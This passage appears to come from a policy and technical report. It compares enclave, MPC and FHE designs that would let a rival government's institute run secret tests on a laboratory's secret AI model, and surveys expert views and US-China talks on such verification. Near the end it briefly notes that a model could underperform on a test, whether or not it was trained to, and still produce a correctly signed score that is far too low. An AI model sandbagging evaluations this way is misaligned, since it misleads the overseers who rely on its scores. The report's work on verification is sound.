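The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, and most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. The paper says the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor.

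The enclave does not seem to have changed the scores much, but the compressed model did worse than the original on the knowledge test. In a test of hazardous knowledge, a similar drop could make a model look safer than it is. The design lets an enclave do the compression and sign a record that links the two versions, so the laboratory can't swap in a different model at this stage. But the record does not show that both versions are equally capable. Now that graphics processors support enclaves, the two governments should test the full model.

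Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the score more trustworthy, but it also increases the risk that the secrets leak. If three types of enclave each had an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that all three were broken, leaving no sound attestation, would be 0.1%. The chance that at least one was broken and leaked the secrets would be 27%. Using several enclaves could therefore suit a model with public weights, but not the laboratory's secret model.

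### Trials with MPC and FHE

The closest cryptographic counterpart to the Gemini pilot is a medical trial. In Microsoft's *EzPC*, a Stanford team supplied a model for detecting lung diseases in chest X-rays, and a research centre called CARING supplied 500 labelled images from patients. Two cloud machines ran the model under MPC, so Stanford didn't have to show CARING the model and CARING didn't have to show Stanford the images.

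Each image took 15 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as without encryption. The whole test took five days and cost less than $100. This is good evidence that two institutions can complete a useful test under MPC. But the model has 7 million weights, over 1,000 times fewer than Llama-3-8B, and it needs only one pass per image.

Microsoft illustrates the method with the question of whether the model's accuracy is above 70%. A yes or no reveals at most one bit, much less than a whole-number score would. Two governments could adapt this question, and a yes or no would be enough if their agreement only required the model to stay below a certain level of hazardous capability.

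Other projects have gone beyond counting right answers. PETA (Privacy Enabled Testing for AI) covers three properties of a model. The figures below are second-hand, from *PETA*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting. The summary does not give the number of weights in any model.

| Property | What the test asks | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Is the model right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure? | FHE | 242 seconds for the main calculation |
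| Resilience | How small a change to an image makes the model give a different answer? | MPC | 2.5 hours for VGG, an image classifier |
| Fairness | Does the model treat different groups of people equally? | MPC | 4.7 hours to prepare the data and 39 minutes to compute the results |

The 242 seconds exclude bootstrapping. Avoiding bootstrapping may require the user to decrypt and re-encrypt values partway through, which makes reaction attacks possible. The resilience test took only 1.28 hours when it changed just the important parts of each image. The test used CrypTen, whose method of dropping digits fails the standard definition of two-party security. The times therefore show that such tests are feasible for small models, but not that this version would be safe against a rival.

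*PrivFair* (2022) also uses MPC to check fairness while hiding both the model and the test data. It demonstrates this on logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and on small image networks. *Enabling Privacy-preserving Model Evaluation in Federated Learning via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) uses FHE to evaluate models that several parties train together without pooling their data.

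These tests would mean little if the laboratory could submit a different model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, an MPC system that checks secret inputs against short commitments. The researchers report that this check is up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on hashing or homomorphic commitments. Arc could therefore avoid much of the computation needed to hash billions of weights under MPC.

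At least one company, LinkedIn, has moved beyond trials. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes its system, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) presents a later version. One team has estimates of how likely people are to belong to each racial or ethnic group. Another team has an AI model and its results for the same people. The two teams compute group averages without showing each other their records.

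For example, suppose the model recommends someone with a 0.9 probability of belonging to a group, but not someone with a 0.2 probability. The group's estimated recommendation rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The teams compute only weighted sums under encryption, so they don't need FHE. But the system avoids the two hardest parts of the problem, because the model runs unencrypted beforehand and both teams work for the same company.

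None of these MPC and FHE projects tested a proprietary language model, and no published trial seems to have done so. The speed measurements used language models whose weights anyone can download. A laboratory and an institute could begin with the laboratory's request filter, which is small enough for FHE, and each side would still have a real secret to protect.

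## Designs that combine enclaves with cryptography

FHE alone hides the institute's questions but doesn't show that the laboratory ran the agreed model. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) presents Argos, which uses trusted hardware to show this. Argos slowed small FHE computations by about 3%, far less than a succinct proof would. The hardware never holds the decryption key, so a laboratory that broke into it would still see only encrypted questions.

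*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a trusted computer can offer: keeping data secret, showing that it ran the right program, and staying available. Technologies differ in which of these they offer, which is the main reason to combine them. This table shows what each part of each design protects.

| Design | Secrecy of the questions | Secrecy of the weights | Correct score |
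|---|---|---|---|
| An enclave checks an FHE computation | FHE | The weights stay at the laboratory | Enclave |
| Trusted modules prepare the random numbers for MPC | Modules | Modules | Modules and tags on the shares |
| An enclave sends masked arithmetic to faster chips | Enclave and masks | None from the host | Enclave and random checks |
| Enclaves run MPC with each other | Secret sharing and enclaves | Secret sharing and enclaves | MPC checks or enclaves |
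| An enclave runs the model and MPC grades the answers | Enclave | Enclave | Enclave for the answers, MPC for the grading |

### When a second safeguard helps

Suppose a design has two safeguards that each fail independently with probability 0.1. If an attacker has to break both, the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If breaking either one is enough, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Adding the second safeguard makes the attack a tenth as likely to succeed in the first case and almost twice as likely in the second.

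Using two enclaves can make the questions harder to steal but the score easier to falsify. If each enclave holds one share of the questions, an attacker has to read both shares to recover the questions. But if the score is right only when both enclaves follow the protocol, an attacker can falsify it by breaking either one. Each extra part that the test needs also makes the test easier to stop, since it can't finish if any of those parts fails.

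### Checking FHE with a chip that holds no secrets

Argos uses a TPM, the kind of separate security chip mentioned earlier, to sign a record of the computation. If the laboratory hosted the test, it would work roughly like this:

1. When the machine starts a small program called the security monitor, the processor hashes the program and the TPM stores the hash.
2. The monitor isolates the FHE program from the operating system and hashes it too.
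3. The institute sends its encrypted questions. It doesn't need to check the machine first, because the questions stay encrypted there.
4. The monitor adds a hash of every input and output to a transcript. The transcript can also include a commitment to the laboratory's weights.
5. The TPM signs the finished transcript.
6. The institute checks the signature and all the hashes. It decrypts the result only if everything matches.

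Argos exposes little to side-channel attacks because its only secret is the TPM's signing key, which never enters the main processor or its memory. An interposer that only reads memory traffic, like the one in TEE.fail, should therefore be unable to obtain the key.

Drean and colleagues built Argos on a 2017 Dell desktop and timed the same three small computations as the 2023 study of verifiable FHE. The largest took 4.38 milliseconds without Argos and 4.45 with it. These times leave out the TPM's signature, which takes about 0.2 seconds, or 45 times as long as the largest computation. But a test needs only one signature, so this delay hardly matters if the test takes hours. Two larger encrypted applications, a database search and a comparison of two lists, ran up to 8% slower with Argos.

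Hashing the weights would take longer. In the database test, Argos hashed about 134 MB in 0.465 seconds. At that rate, the 16 GB of weights in Llama-3-8B would take about a minute, which is still short compared with an encrypted test.

The main obstacle to testing language models with Argos is that it runs FHE on an ordinary processor, while the fastest encrypted language models need graphics processors. Without a graphics processor, Cachemir takes more than four hours per token. Someone would have to extend the monitor's protection to a graphics processor or find a way for the monitor to check the graphics processor's work. If the 3% overhead still applied, TurboFHE's time for a short question would rise from 94.5 seconds to about 97 seconds.

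The agreed program must also check that the laboratory's weights are in range, which prevents some reaction attacks. Drean and colleagues' Argos makes a similar check before it searches a database. The program should also add the flooding noise that protects the weights, because if the laboratory added it afterwards, the result would no longer match the transcript.

To falsify a result, the laboratory has to steal the TPM's key, find a bug in the monitor or interfere with the hardware. Drean and colleagues concede that physical fault injection, which disturbs a chip so that it makes mistakes, could work, but they mostly leave physical attacks out of scope. Argos does not encrypt or authenticate its memory, so an interposer that changes data, like the one in Battering RAM, could probably alter the computation. The laboratory might also tamper with the wires that carry measurements to the TPM.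 A state that hosts the machine could try all of these attacks.

If one of these attacks on the hardware succeeds, the laboratory can return a false score, but it still can't read the questions unless a reaction attack also succeeds. Both sides then have roughly the same protection as they would with FHE alone.

In Litchev and Ouyang's encrypted search, the signing program likewise has no decryption key. Two queries over 32,768 items took about 9.8 seconds, but Litchev and Ouyang assumed that the program was protected and did not build it on enclave hardware.

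The arrangement is less attractive to the laboratory if someone else hosts the test. Chex-Mix, which Drean and colleagues cite, uses FHE and relies on an SGX enclave to keep the model's weights secret. It takes 142% longer to run than semi-honest FHE. If a neutral state hosted such a system and broke the enclave, it could read the weights, although the questions would remain encrypted.

### Hardware that prepares the random numbers

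Xue and colleagues replace the dealer in maliciously secure MPC with a small protected module beside each party's graphics processor. Their design works as follows:

1. The two modules attest to each other and agree on a secret key that neither host can see.
2. Each module uses this key to generate its own party's random numbers when they are needed, so nobody has to deliver or store them.
3. The graphics processors do the large multiplications on tagged shares.
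4. Before the parties use a revealed number, the modules freeze a copy of it, choose a secret random check and apply the check to the frozen copy. The host therefore can't adapt its error to the check or swap the number afterwards.
5. The modules release a result only if its check succeeds, and never use the same random numbers twice.

The modules also do not tag any number supplied by a host. Without this rule, the laboratory could submit a false value, get a valid tag for it and pass every later check.

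This table gives the times and the amount of prepared material for BERT-Base on a local network. The times combine measurements with modelled hardware.

| Arrangement | Protection against cheating | Material to deliver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer and graphics processors | Semi-honest | 17.1 GB | 18.8 s |
| Trusted modules | Semi-honest | 0.1 GB | 1.42 s |
| Dealer and graphics processors | Malicious | 37.6 GB | 43.9 s |
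| Trusted modules | Malicious | Less than 1 MB | 3.83 s |

The figures for LLaMA2-7B are also modelled. A semi-honest run on 128 tokens needs 256 GB of prepared material, and Xue and colleagues assume that malicious security multiplies this by 2.2, to about 563 GB. Sending that over their 1 GB per second network would take more than nine minutes per forward pass. The modules avoid this transfer, but nobody has timed a complete run of LLaMA2-7B on chips that contain them.

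The estimates also depend on how fast a graphics processor (GPU) can do exact arithmetic modulo a prime. Xue and colleagues assume that each matrix multiplication takes 1.25 times as long this way as with ordinary whole numbers. They write that they calibrated this factor with GPU benchmarks, but say in the same sentence that the GPU test needed to calibrate it has not been run. If the true factor is 2, the estimated time for BERT-Base rises from 3.83 to 5.39 seconds.

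A more serious problem is that each module knows both the masks and the masked numbers, so it can calculate the secrets. A dealer knows the masks but never sees the masked numbers. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that extracting either module's secrets is enough to break privacy, whereas an attacker in the dealer-based design needs both the dealer's masks and a server's data.

The probabilities used above put the two options at 0.19 and 0.01, but the gap is smaller between rivals, because each already controls one server and needs only the dealer's help. The laboratory and the institute would have to decide whether a neutral dealer is less likely to collude than a rival is to break a chip in its own building. The proof and the speed estimates do not help much with that decision, and the proof does not cover physical attacks on the modules.

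The modules would take up only 0.046% of the area of an A100 chip, but nobody can add them to an existing A100. A chipmaker would therefore have to build a new product, and both rivals would have to trust that chipmaker. A separate plug-in card could do the same work, with a modelled time of 3.87 seconds for BERT-Base, but the security proof covers only modules inside the graphics chip.

### Masked arithmetic on faster chips

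*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) is a method for speeding up neural networks in Intel's SGX, which at the time had only 128 MB of protected memory and no protected graphics processor. The enclave does the nonlinear steps itself and sends the multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor after masking the inputs.

Suppose the rows of a weight matrix are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the secret input is (5, 6), and all arithmetic is modulo 101. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a random mask, (50, 90), and multiplies it by the matrix to get (28, 5). It later adds the mask to the input and sends the sum, (55, 96), to the graphics processor, which multiplies it by the matrix and returns (45, 44). Both vectors look random to anyone without the mask. The enclave subtracts (28, 5) from the returned vector and gets the right answer, (17, 39).

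The enclave then checks the answer without repeating the multiplication. Beforehand, it secretly chose two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and used them to combine the rows of the matrix as 2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 16). The sums 2 × 17 + 3 × 39 and 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 should be equal, and both are 50 modulo 101. If the graphics processor had changed the 39 to 40, the first sum would have been 53. A false answer has at most a 1 in 101 chance of passing, and *Slalom* reduces that chance by using a much larger prime.

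On several image classifiers, this gave 4 to 11 times the throughput of running everything in the enclave. Without the masks, when only correctness mattered, throughput was 6 to 20 times as high. The figures with masks leave out the work of preparing them, which requires the enclave to multiply each new mask by the weights. That takes as much arithmetic as multiplying the input itself. The method with masks works well if the enclave can prepare them while idle between requests, but it would not shorten a long test that keeps the enclave busy.

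*Slalom* does not cover attention in language models, because the enclave must know a weight matrix in advance to prepare a mask, and in attention both matrices are secret. The enclave would have to do these multiplications itself or mask both matrices with triples, as in MPC. Among the later designs that Xue and colleagues mention, DarKnight also sends linear layers to untrusted graphics processors, while PPMLAC and STAMP use small trusted modules to prepare random numbers or do the nonlinear steps.

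*Slalom* exposes the weights to the graphics processor. This would not matter if the laboratory hosted the test, since it already has the weights, but it rules out the design for a host at the institute or in a neutral country. Wherever the test is hosted, anyone who breaks the enclave can read the questions and falsify the score. Modern graphics processors have their own enclaves, which run at close to full speed, so there is little reason to use *Slalom* for the whole model.

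Its checking method may still be useful for Argos. A graphics processor could do the FHE arithmetic while the monitor checks random combinations of the results. The monitor would not need to mask the data, because it would already be encrypted. FHE includes rounding steps that this check does not cover, so someone would have to design separate checks for those.

### Splitting secrets between enclaves

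Another approach divides the secrets between enclaves from different manufacturers. The enclaves have to run MPC with each other to keep the weights divided during the test. If only the key to the weights were split, one enclave would have to reassemble the key and hold the whole model while running it.

If one server uses an Intel enclave and the other an AMD enclave, and a neutral state hosts both, an attacker has to read the memory of both servers to recover the questions or the weights. The servers should use a maliciously secure protocol, since otherwise an attacker could break one enclave and use its server to cheat. CrypTFlow instead uses SGX to make a semi-honest protocol secure against malicious parties, but this protection disappears if someone breaks the enclave. Drean and colleagues give CrypTFlow's overhead as three times that of the semi-honest protocol.

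If each of two enclaves has a 0.1 chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.01 only if the failures are independent. They probably aren't, since Battering RAM and TEE.fail both worked on Intel and AMD chips. Suppose half of each chip's risk comes from a flaw they share. That flaw has a 0.05 chance of breaking both chips at once, so the chance that both are broken is about 0.053, more than five times what it would be if the failures were independent.

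Having one host makes this worse, because a state with the skill, equipment and time to break one enclave probably has them for the other too. If it has a 0.1 chance of breaking the first chip, and a 0.9 chance of breaking the second once it has broken the first, its chance of breaking both is 0.09, so the second enclave adds almost no protection. The same applies if one government can pressure both manufacturers, as the United States could with Intel and AMD.

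Placing the servers in different countries makes the failures more independent, but it brings back the long waits of MPC over a distance.

Enclaves seem most useful for the third server in a three-party protocol, the one run by the neutral state. The neutral state would then have to break the enclave before it could hand its shares to one of the rivals. But a rival that persuaded the neutral state to cooperate could also send experts to help break the enclave, so the two steps would not be independent.

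The laboratory and the institute also need to know that the enclaves run on separate machines. Otherwise, someone with stolen attestation keys could imitate both enclaves on one computer and collect all the shares. The certificates for processor numbers that Sakurai proposes in *TEE Anchor* could help. They also cover Arm's enclaves, although Sakurai could test that version only in an emulator.

If one enclave checks and signs another's report, an attacker who breaks either one can get a false report accepted. Suppose the institute accepts a report from an AMD enclave because an Intel enclave has checked and signed it. Someone who breaks the Intel enclave can sign a false report, and someone who has stolen the AMD key can forge a report that the Intel enclave will accept. A second signature helps only if it shows something the first one cannot, such as which machine the two governments inspected.

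### Encrypting only the grading

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes running a language model in an enclave and using MPC or FHE only for sensitive steps such as adding up scores. The design is meant for a public agency that uses a model to assess grant applications. Bicakci does not build or measure this combination, and considers FHE for whole language models impractical by several orders of magnitude. This seems right for long answers but too pessimistic for multiple-choice tests.

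For a multiple-choice test, the enclave could run the model and split each answer into two shares, one for the laboratory and one for the institute. If the model answers B, the enclave writes the answer as the list (0, 1, 0, 0) before splitting it. The institute encodes and splits its answer key in the same way. The two parties then use MPC to multiply the lists place by place and add up the products, which gives 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. They add the marks for all the questions and reveal only the total.

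Grading 1,000 questions with four options each takes 4,000 multiplications. Each party would send about 64 kB in a semi-honest protocol, and somewhat more with malicious security. Even between distant countries, the grading should take about a second or less. Written answers are harder to grade because the grader is usually another language model. That model would have to run inside the enclave, or the test would again need all the computation and communication of running a language model under MPC.

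This protects the answer key and the marks for individual questions. The institute could also enter (0, 0, 0, 0) in the key for some questions so that they don't count, and the laboratory would not know which ones. But a host that breaks the enclave can still read the questions and the weights, and replace the model's answers before MPC begins.

The design would be more useful if institutes from several countries tested the same model. Each could keep its own score secret while MPC calculated the average. A neutral country might then join without revealing which kinds of hazardous knowledge it can test for.

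Bicakci also proposes a signed record that links the original document, the version the model read, the model itself, the scoring rules and the output. The two governments could keep this record in case they later disagreed about a score. He stresses that attestation can show which model and rules produced an output, but not that the evaluation was fair or correct. MPC grading has the same limit, since it computes scores from the answer key even if the key is bad.

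### Which design is closest to use

This ranking assumes that the two governments want to test a language model and can pay for ordinary engineering but can't wait for a new generation of chips.

| Rank | Design | What exists | What someone has to build first | Tests it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enclave with MPC grading | Enclave pilots with a commercial language model; standard methods for adding and comparing under MPC | A small grading protocol connected to the attested program | Long answers and tools; MPC grading suits multiple choice and fixed marks |
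| 2 | FHE checked by trusted hardware | Argos, running small computations on a desktop computer | Protection or checks for graphics processors, and better physical security | Multiple choice and very short answers |
| 3 | MPC between enclaves | Both parts separately; CrypTFlow as an early combination | Maliciously secure MPC for large language models, with agreed sites and machines | Multiple choice and short answers |
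| 4 | Masked arithmetic | *Slalom*, for image classifiers | A method for attention and enough prepared masks | In principle the same as an enclave, but slower |
| 5 | Trusted modules for MPC | A reference program on an ordinary processor and modelled hardware | New graphics chips, followed by tests with hostile hosts | Multiple choice and short answers |

MPC grading ranks first because its parts already exist and it requires little cryptographic computation. It also adds the least protection, so it would suit a test on a server that both delegations guard. The next two designs rank close together. A system like Argos needs new work on graphics processors, but it can start from a working prototype and leaves only one machine to inspect. MPC between enclaves could use existing graphics processors, but very few language-model protocols offer the malicious security this design needs.

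*Slalom* ranks above the trusted modules only because it is working software that runs on existing chips. For a new project, the modules are probably the better investment, since they are designed for transformers and to withstand a malicious host. But a chip takes years to design and manufacture, and a rival might refuse to trust one made by the other side's industry.

If the governments can fund only one design, a system like Argos seems the best choice for short tests. Most of the other designs rely on an enclave to protect at least one side's secrets. If an attacker broke into an Argos machine, the questions would stay encrypted and the weights would stay where they were. A first trial could use the laboratory's request filter, while a skilled team tries to produce a false result that passes the institute's checks.

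## Expert assessments of what rivals could accept

A secure design is useless if either government refuses to take part. Researchers who study verification between states broadly agree that enclaves are good enough to start testing commercial models, but not to protect a state's most sensitive secrets. They say much less about FHE and MPC. American analysts disagree about how far talks with China should go, and some would keep access to American models off the agenda.

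### Enough to get started

Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that confidential computing, the industry's name for enclaves on modern chips, is "probably enough to get us started". His main evidence is the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI, which he thinks companies and safety institutes could repeat at scale today. He prefers programs to human inspectors, who remember what they have seen, because both sides can read a program in full and confirm that it keeps nothing.

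The trial is weak evidence of what rivals could accept, because it used GPT-2, public questions and partners who wanted it to succeed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with which Harack is affiliated, is more cautious about scale and describes confidential computing as usable today for low-sensitivity work "at a limited scale".

Harack limits his claim to work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current enclaves if the United States or China tried hard to break them. The running case seems more sensitive than that, because a rival would want to steal the laboratory's model, and Harack's example of a test that has to stay secret is one about biological weapons. By his standard, the two governments could begin with a model already on sale and questions that would do little harm if they leaked.

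### Nearly solved in theory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the attacker is a well-resourced state. They consider secure evaluation nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that existing chips are secure enough to use between countries.

They require that the evaluator test the right model, that both sides keep their secrets, and that the test measure what it is meant to measure. The table gives their rough estimates of how long the necessary research and development would take from November 2024.

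| What has to be ready | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Enclaves for secure evaluations | 1–4 years |
| Enclave evidence that the tested model is also the one in use | 1–4 years |
| A secure record of every change to a model | 1–3 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years |
| A better science of evaluation | 1–5 years |
| Proof that a test drew out a model's full ability | 1–5 years, but perhaps impossible for very advanced systems |

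Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's enclaves worked with only one graphics processor, but engineers have since measured them on eight. They also warned that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security, and that secure evaluations could take several years if existing hardware had unfixable flaws. The interposer attacks of 2025 suggest that server processors do have such a flaw, because no update can change how Intel's current chips encrypt memory. The lower end of the estimate for enclaves therefore looks too optimistic unless both sides guard the machine.

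Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could watch the laboratory's staff run the test, although they might also learn things the laboratory wants to hide. Harack prefers programs because of this risk. Scher and Thiergart also list another option if secure technology is unavailable: a state could steal its rival's model and test it at home. The institute would learn a great deal this way, but theft is what the laboratory most wants to prevent.

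The experts are more worried about the quality of the tests, which none of the technologies compared here can improve. Keeping the questions secret stops the laboratory from training its model on the exact test, but the laboratory could still train it to do badly on the whole subject. The model might also underperform without being trained to. In either case, an enclave would produce a correctly signed score that is far too low.

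### Simpler equipment and a neutral building

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, want to avoid relying on a single test in a single enclave. Applied to the running case, their proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. While the laboratory's data centre does its normal work, trusted equipment records cryptographic commitments to the weights, code and data in use.
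2. The laboratory later sends the weights to a neutral data centre, which both governments have helped to build and secure so that neither can read the data inside.
3. A program there checks that the weights match the earlier commitments.
4. The institute runs its secret tests on them, and only the result leaves the building.

This deals with input substitution better than a one-off test, because the commitments come from the machines that do the laboratory's real work. A laboratory that submitted a weaker model would need to have run that model in its data centre too, or to have hidden the machines that ran the stronger one.

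The commitments in the first step could come from the enclave features of existing AI chips, or from separate devices on the network cables that record commitments to all the traffic. Such devices do a narrow job and don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could inspect them or make them together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these devices within several months. New security features inside AI chips would take several years. Nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei guard their designs closely.

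Harack and colleagues concede that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time involved in the network devices. They suggest using both methods in parallel, since the two rely on different sources of trust. That would give the institute two independent records of which model the laboratory ran. It would not protect the secrets any better, because both methods put the weights and questions in the same neutral data centre.

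The laboratory might object to this building more than to anything else in the plan, because its weights would leave its premises, a risk it could avoid by hosting the test itself. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. This resembles jointly guarding a single server, but it would last for years and cover every data centre in the agreement.

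The plan also covers only the machines that inspectors know about. Harack and colleagues propose using satellites and spies to look for undeclared sites. Before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, states verified every nuclear arms control agreement without the other side's cooperation. But a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which model is running inside. Spies might find out, but their government may be unable to use the information without revealing how it got it, so the institute could know that the laboratory had submitted a weaker model and be unable to say so safely.

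An engineer inside the laboratory who knows that a stronger model exists could expose a deception that no protocol would detect. Scher and Thiergart recommend protecting whistleblowers, for instance with guarantees of asylum, and estimate that such a programme could be ready within a year. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection alongside technical methods, and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

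Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort, given political will. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover even that.

### Why FHE and MPC receive so little attention

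FHE and MPC are not central to the plans in any of these three assessments. Harack's article mentions neither. Scher and Thiergart's section on secure evaluations relies on enclaves, trusted buildings and people, and their list of useful cryptographic ideas includes signatures, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs but not FHE or MPC. Harack and colleagues' two proposed schemes use cryptography mainly to show which data a computer has processed, and rely on a guarded building to keep the data secret.

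This silence is probably because these researchers want to check training and everyday use across whole data centres. Harack and colleagues expect the world to have millions to tens of millions of AI chips. Slowing all that work by a factor of 3,000 would be impractical, but the same slowdown is bearable for 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not reject the techniques because of computing overhead, and they gave no overhead figures that could be updated.

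When experts dismiss encrypted inference as too slow, the date of their figures matters a great deal. Someone who knew only the projection of several hours per question for NEXUS could reasonably rule out a multiple-choice test that TurboFHE has since made practical.

With FHE, the two governments might not need a neutral building to keep both secrets during short tests. They would still need one, or something like Argos, to check that the laboratory ran the right computation.

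### Chinese and American views

Dong Ting, writing for a Tsinghua University research centre, puts more emphasis on cryptography in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, so that nobody has to take the developer's word for it.

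A proof of this kind might appeal to China because it does not depend on the honesty of an American chipmaker. It hides the weights from outsiders, but in the running case the institute also wants to hide its questions from the laboratory that makes the proof. The laboratory would then have to prove a computation on encrypted data, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, is more guarded. Its abstract describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, and talks with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could do this research in a way both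 trust.

The paper aims to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "the model is safe" could be replaced with "this model answers fewer than 30% of these questions correctly", which an enclave or an FHE program can compute. The governments would still have to agree that the 30% limit means something.

Official talks have not reached this stage. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that neither includes verification or enforcement, and compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices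 for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not require either side to reveal secret test questions or model weights.

The American analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend only a modest exchange of technical practice and would exclude access to US models. If they mean every kind of access, this would rule out the running case, however secure the technology was. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

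The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the same dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a letter from July 2026 in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. A government could help prepare these measures without deciding whether it would ever let a rival test its models.

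### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Experiments could narrow the disagreements about facts, but they cannot settle those about how much risk a government should accept.

| Question | Kind | How the two sides could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How secure is a guarded enclave? | Fact | Let a skilled team with access to the machine try to steal planted secrets |
| How soon will FHE and MPC be fast enough? | Fact | Time the same model and test every year |
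| Can engineers build trustworthy network devices within months? | Fact | Build a prototype that both sides inspect |
| How large a risk of losing the weights is acceptable? | Standard | The laboratory's government decides |
| Which models may a rival test? | Standard | Negotiate |
| How long after a model's first use may the test take place? | Standard | Negotiate |

Harack seems more optimistic about enclaves than Scher and Thiergart, but mostly because he asks whether enclaves can protect a commercial model, while they ask whether enclaves can withstand an attack by a state. All three doubt that today's enclaves would hold against a major power. Harack does disagree with his own institute about whether the technology is ready for use at scale.

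A simple calculation shows when the facts matter. Let B be the value of the test to the laboratory's government, L its loss if the rival steals the weights, and p the probability of theft. If the government simply weighs the expected loss against the benefit, it should agree when

p < B / L.

Suppose one expert puts p at 1% for a guarded enclave and another puts it at 5%. If the loss would be 10 times the benefit, the limit is 10%, and the government should accept the test because both estimates are below it. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%, and the government should refuse because both estimates are above it. The experts' disagreement affects the decision only when the limit is between 1% and 5%. At 50 times the benefit, the limit is 2%, so the government should accept the test if it believes the first expert and refuse if it believes the second.

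Better evidence about enclaves would therefore be most useful for models of moderate value. For a state's most secret model, the government might refuse even if the chance of theft were tiny. It could lower L by waiting until the model is a year old, since stolen weights would then be worth less. But the score would also arrive a year late, which lowers B and might be unacceptable to the institute's government. Harack and colleagues include this kind of delay among the terms states would have to negotiate, along with how much money, security and computing speed they would give up for a little more certainty.

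Expert opinion is a poor guide to what governments would agree to. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries, and the later pilots did not involve adversaries either. Experts can identify designs that would fail against a known attack, but they can't observe how much risk a government would accept, which a government has reason to conceal before it negotiates.

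Nuclear test negotiations offer some evidence of how states behave when they disagree over verification. According to another article in War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree on a complete test ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. Rivals might do the same with AI by agreeing to test only the models they were willing to expose. They would probably leave out their most capable models.
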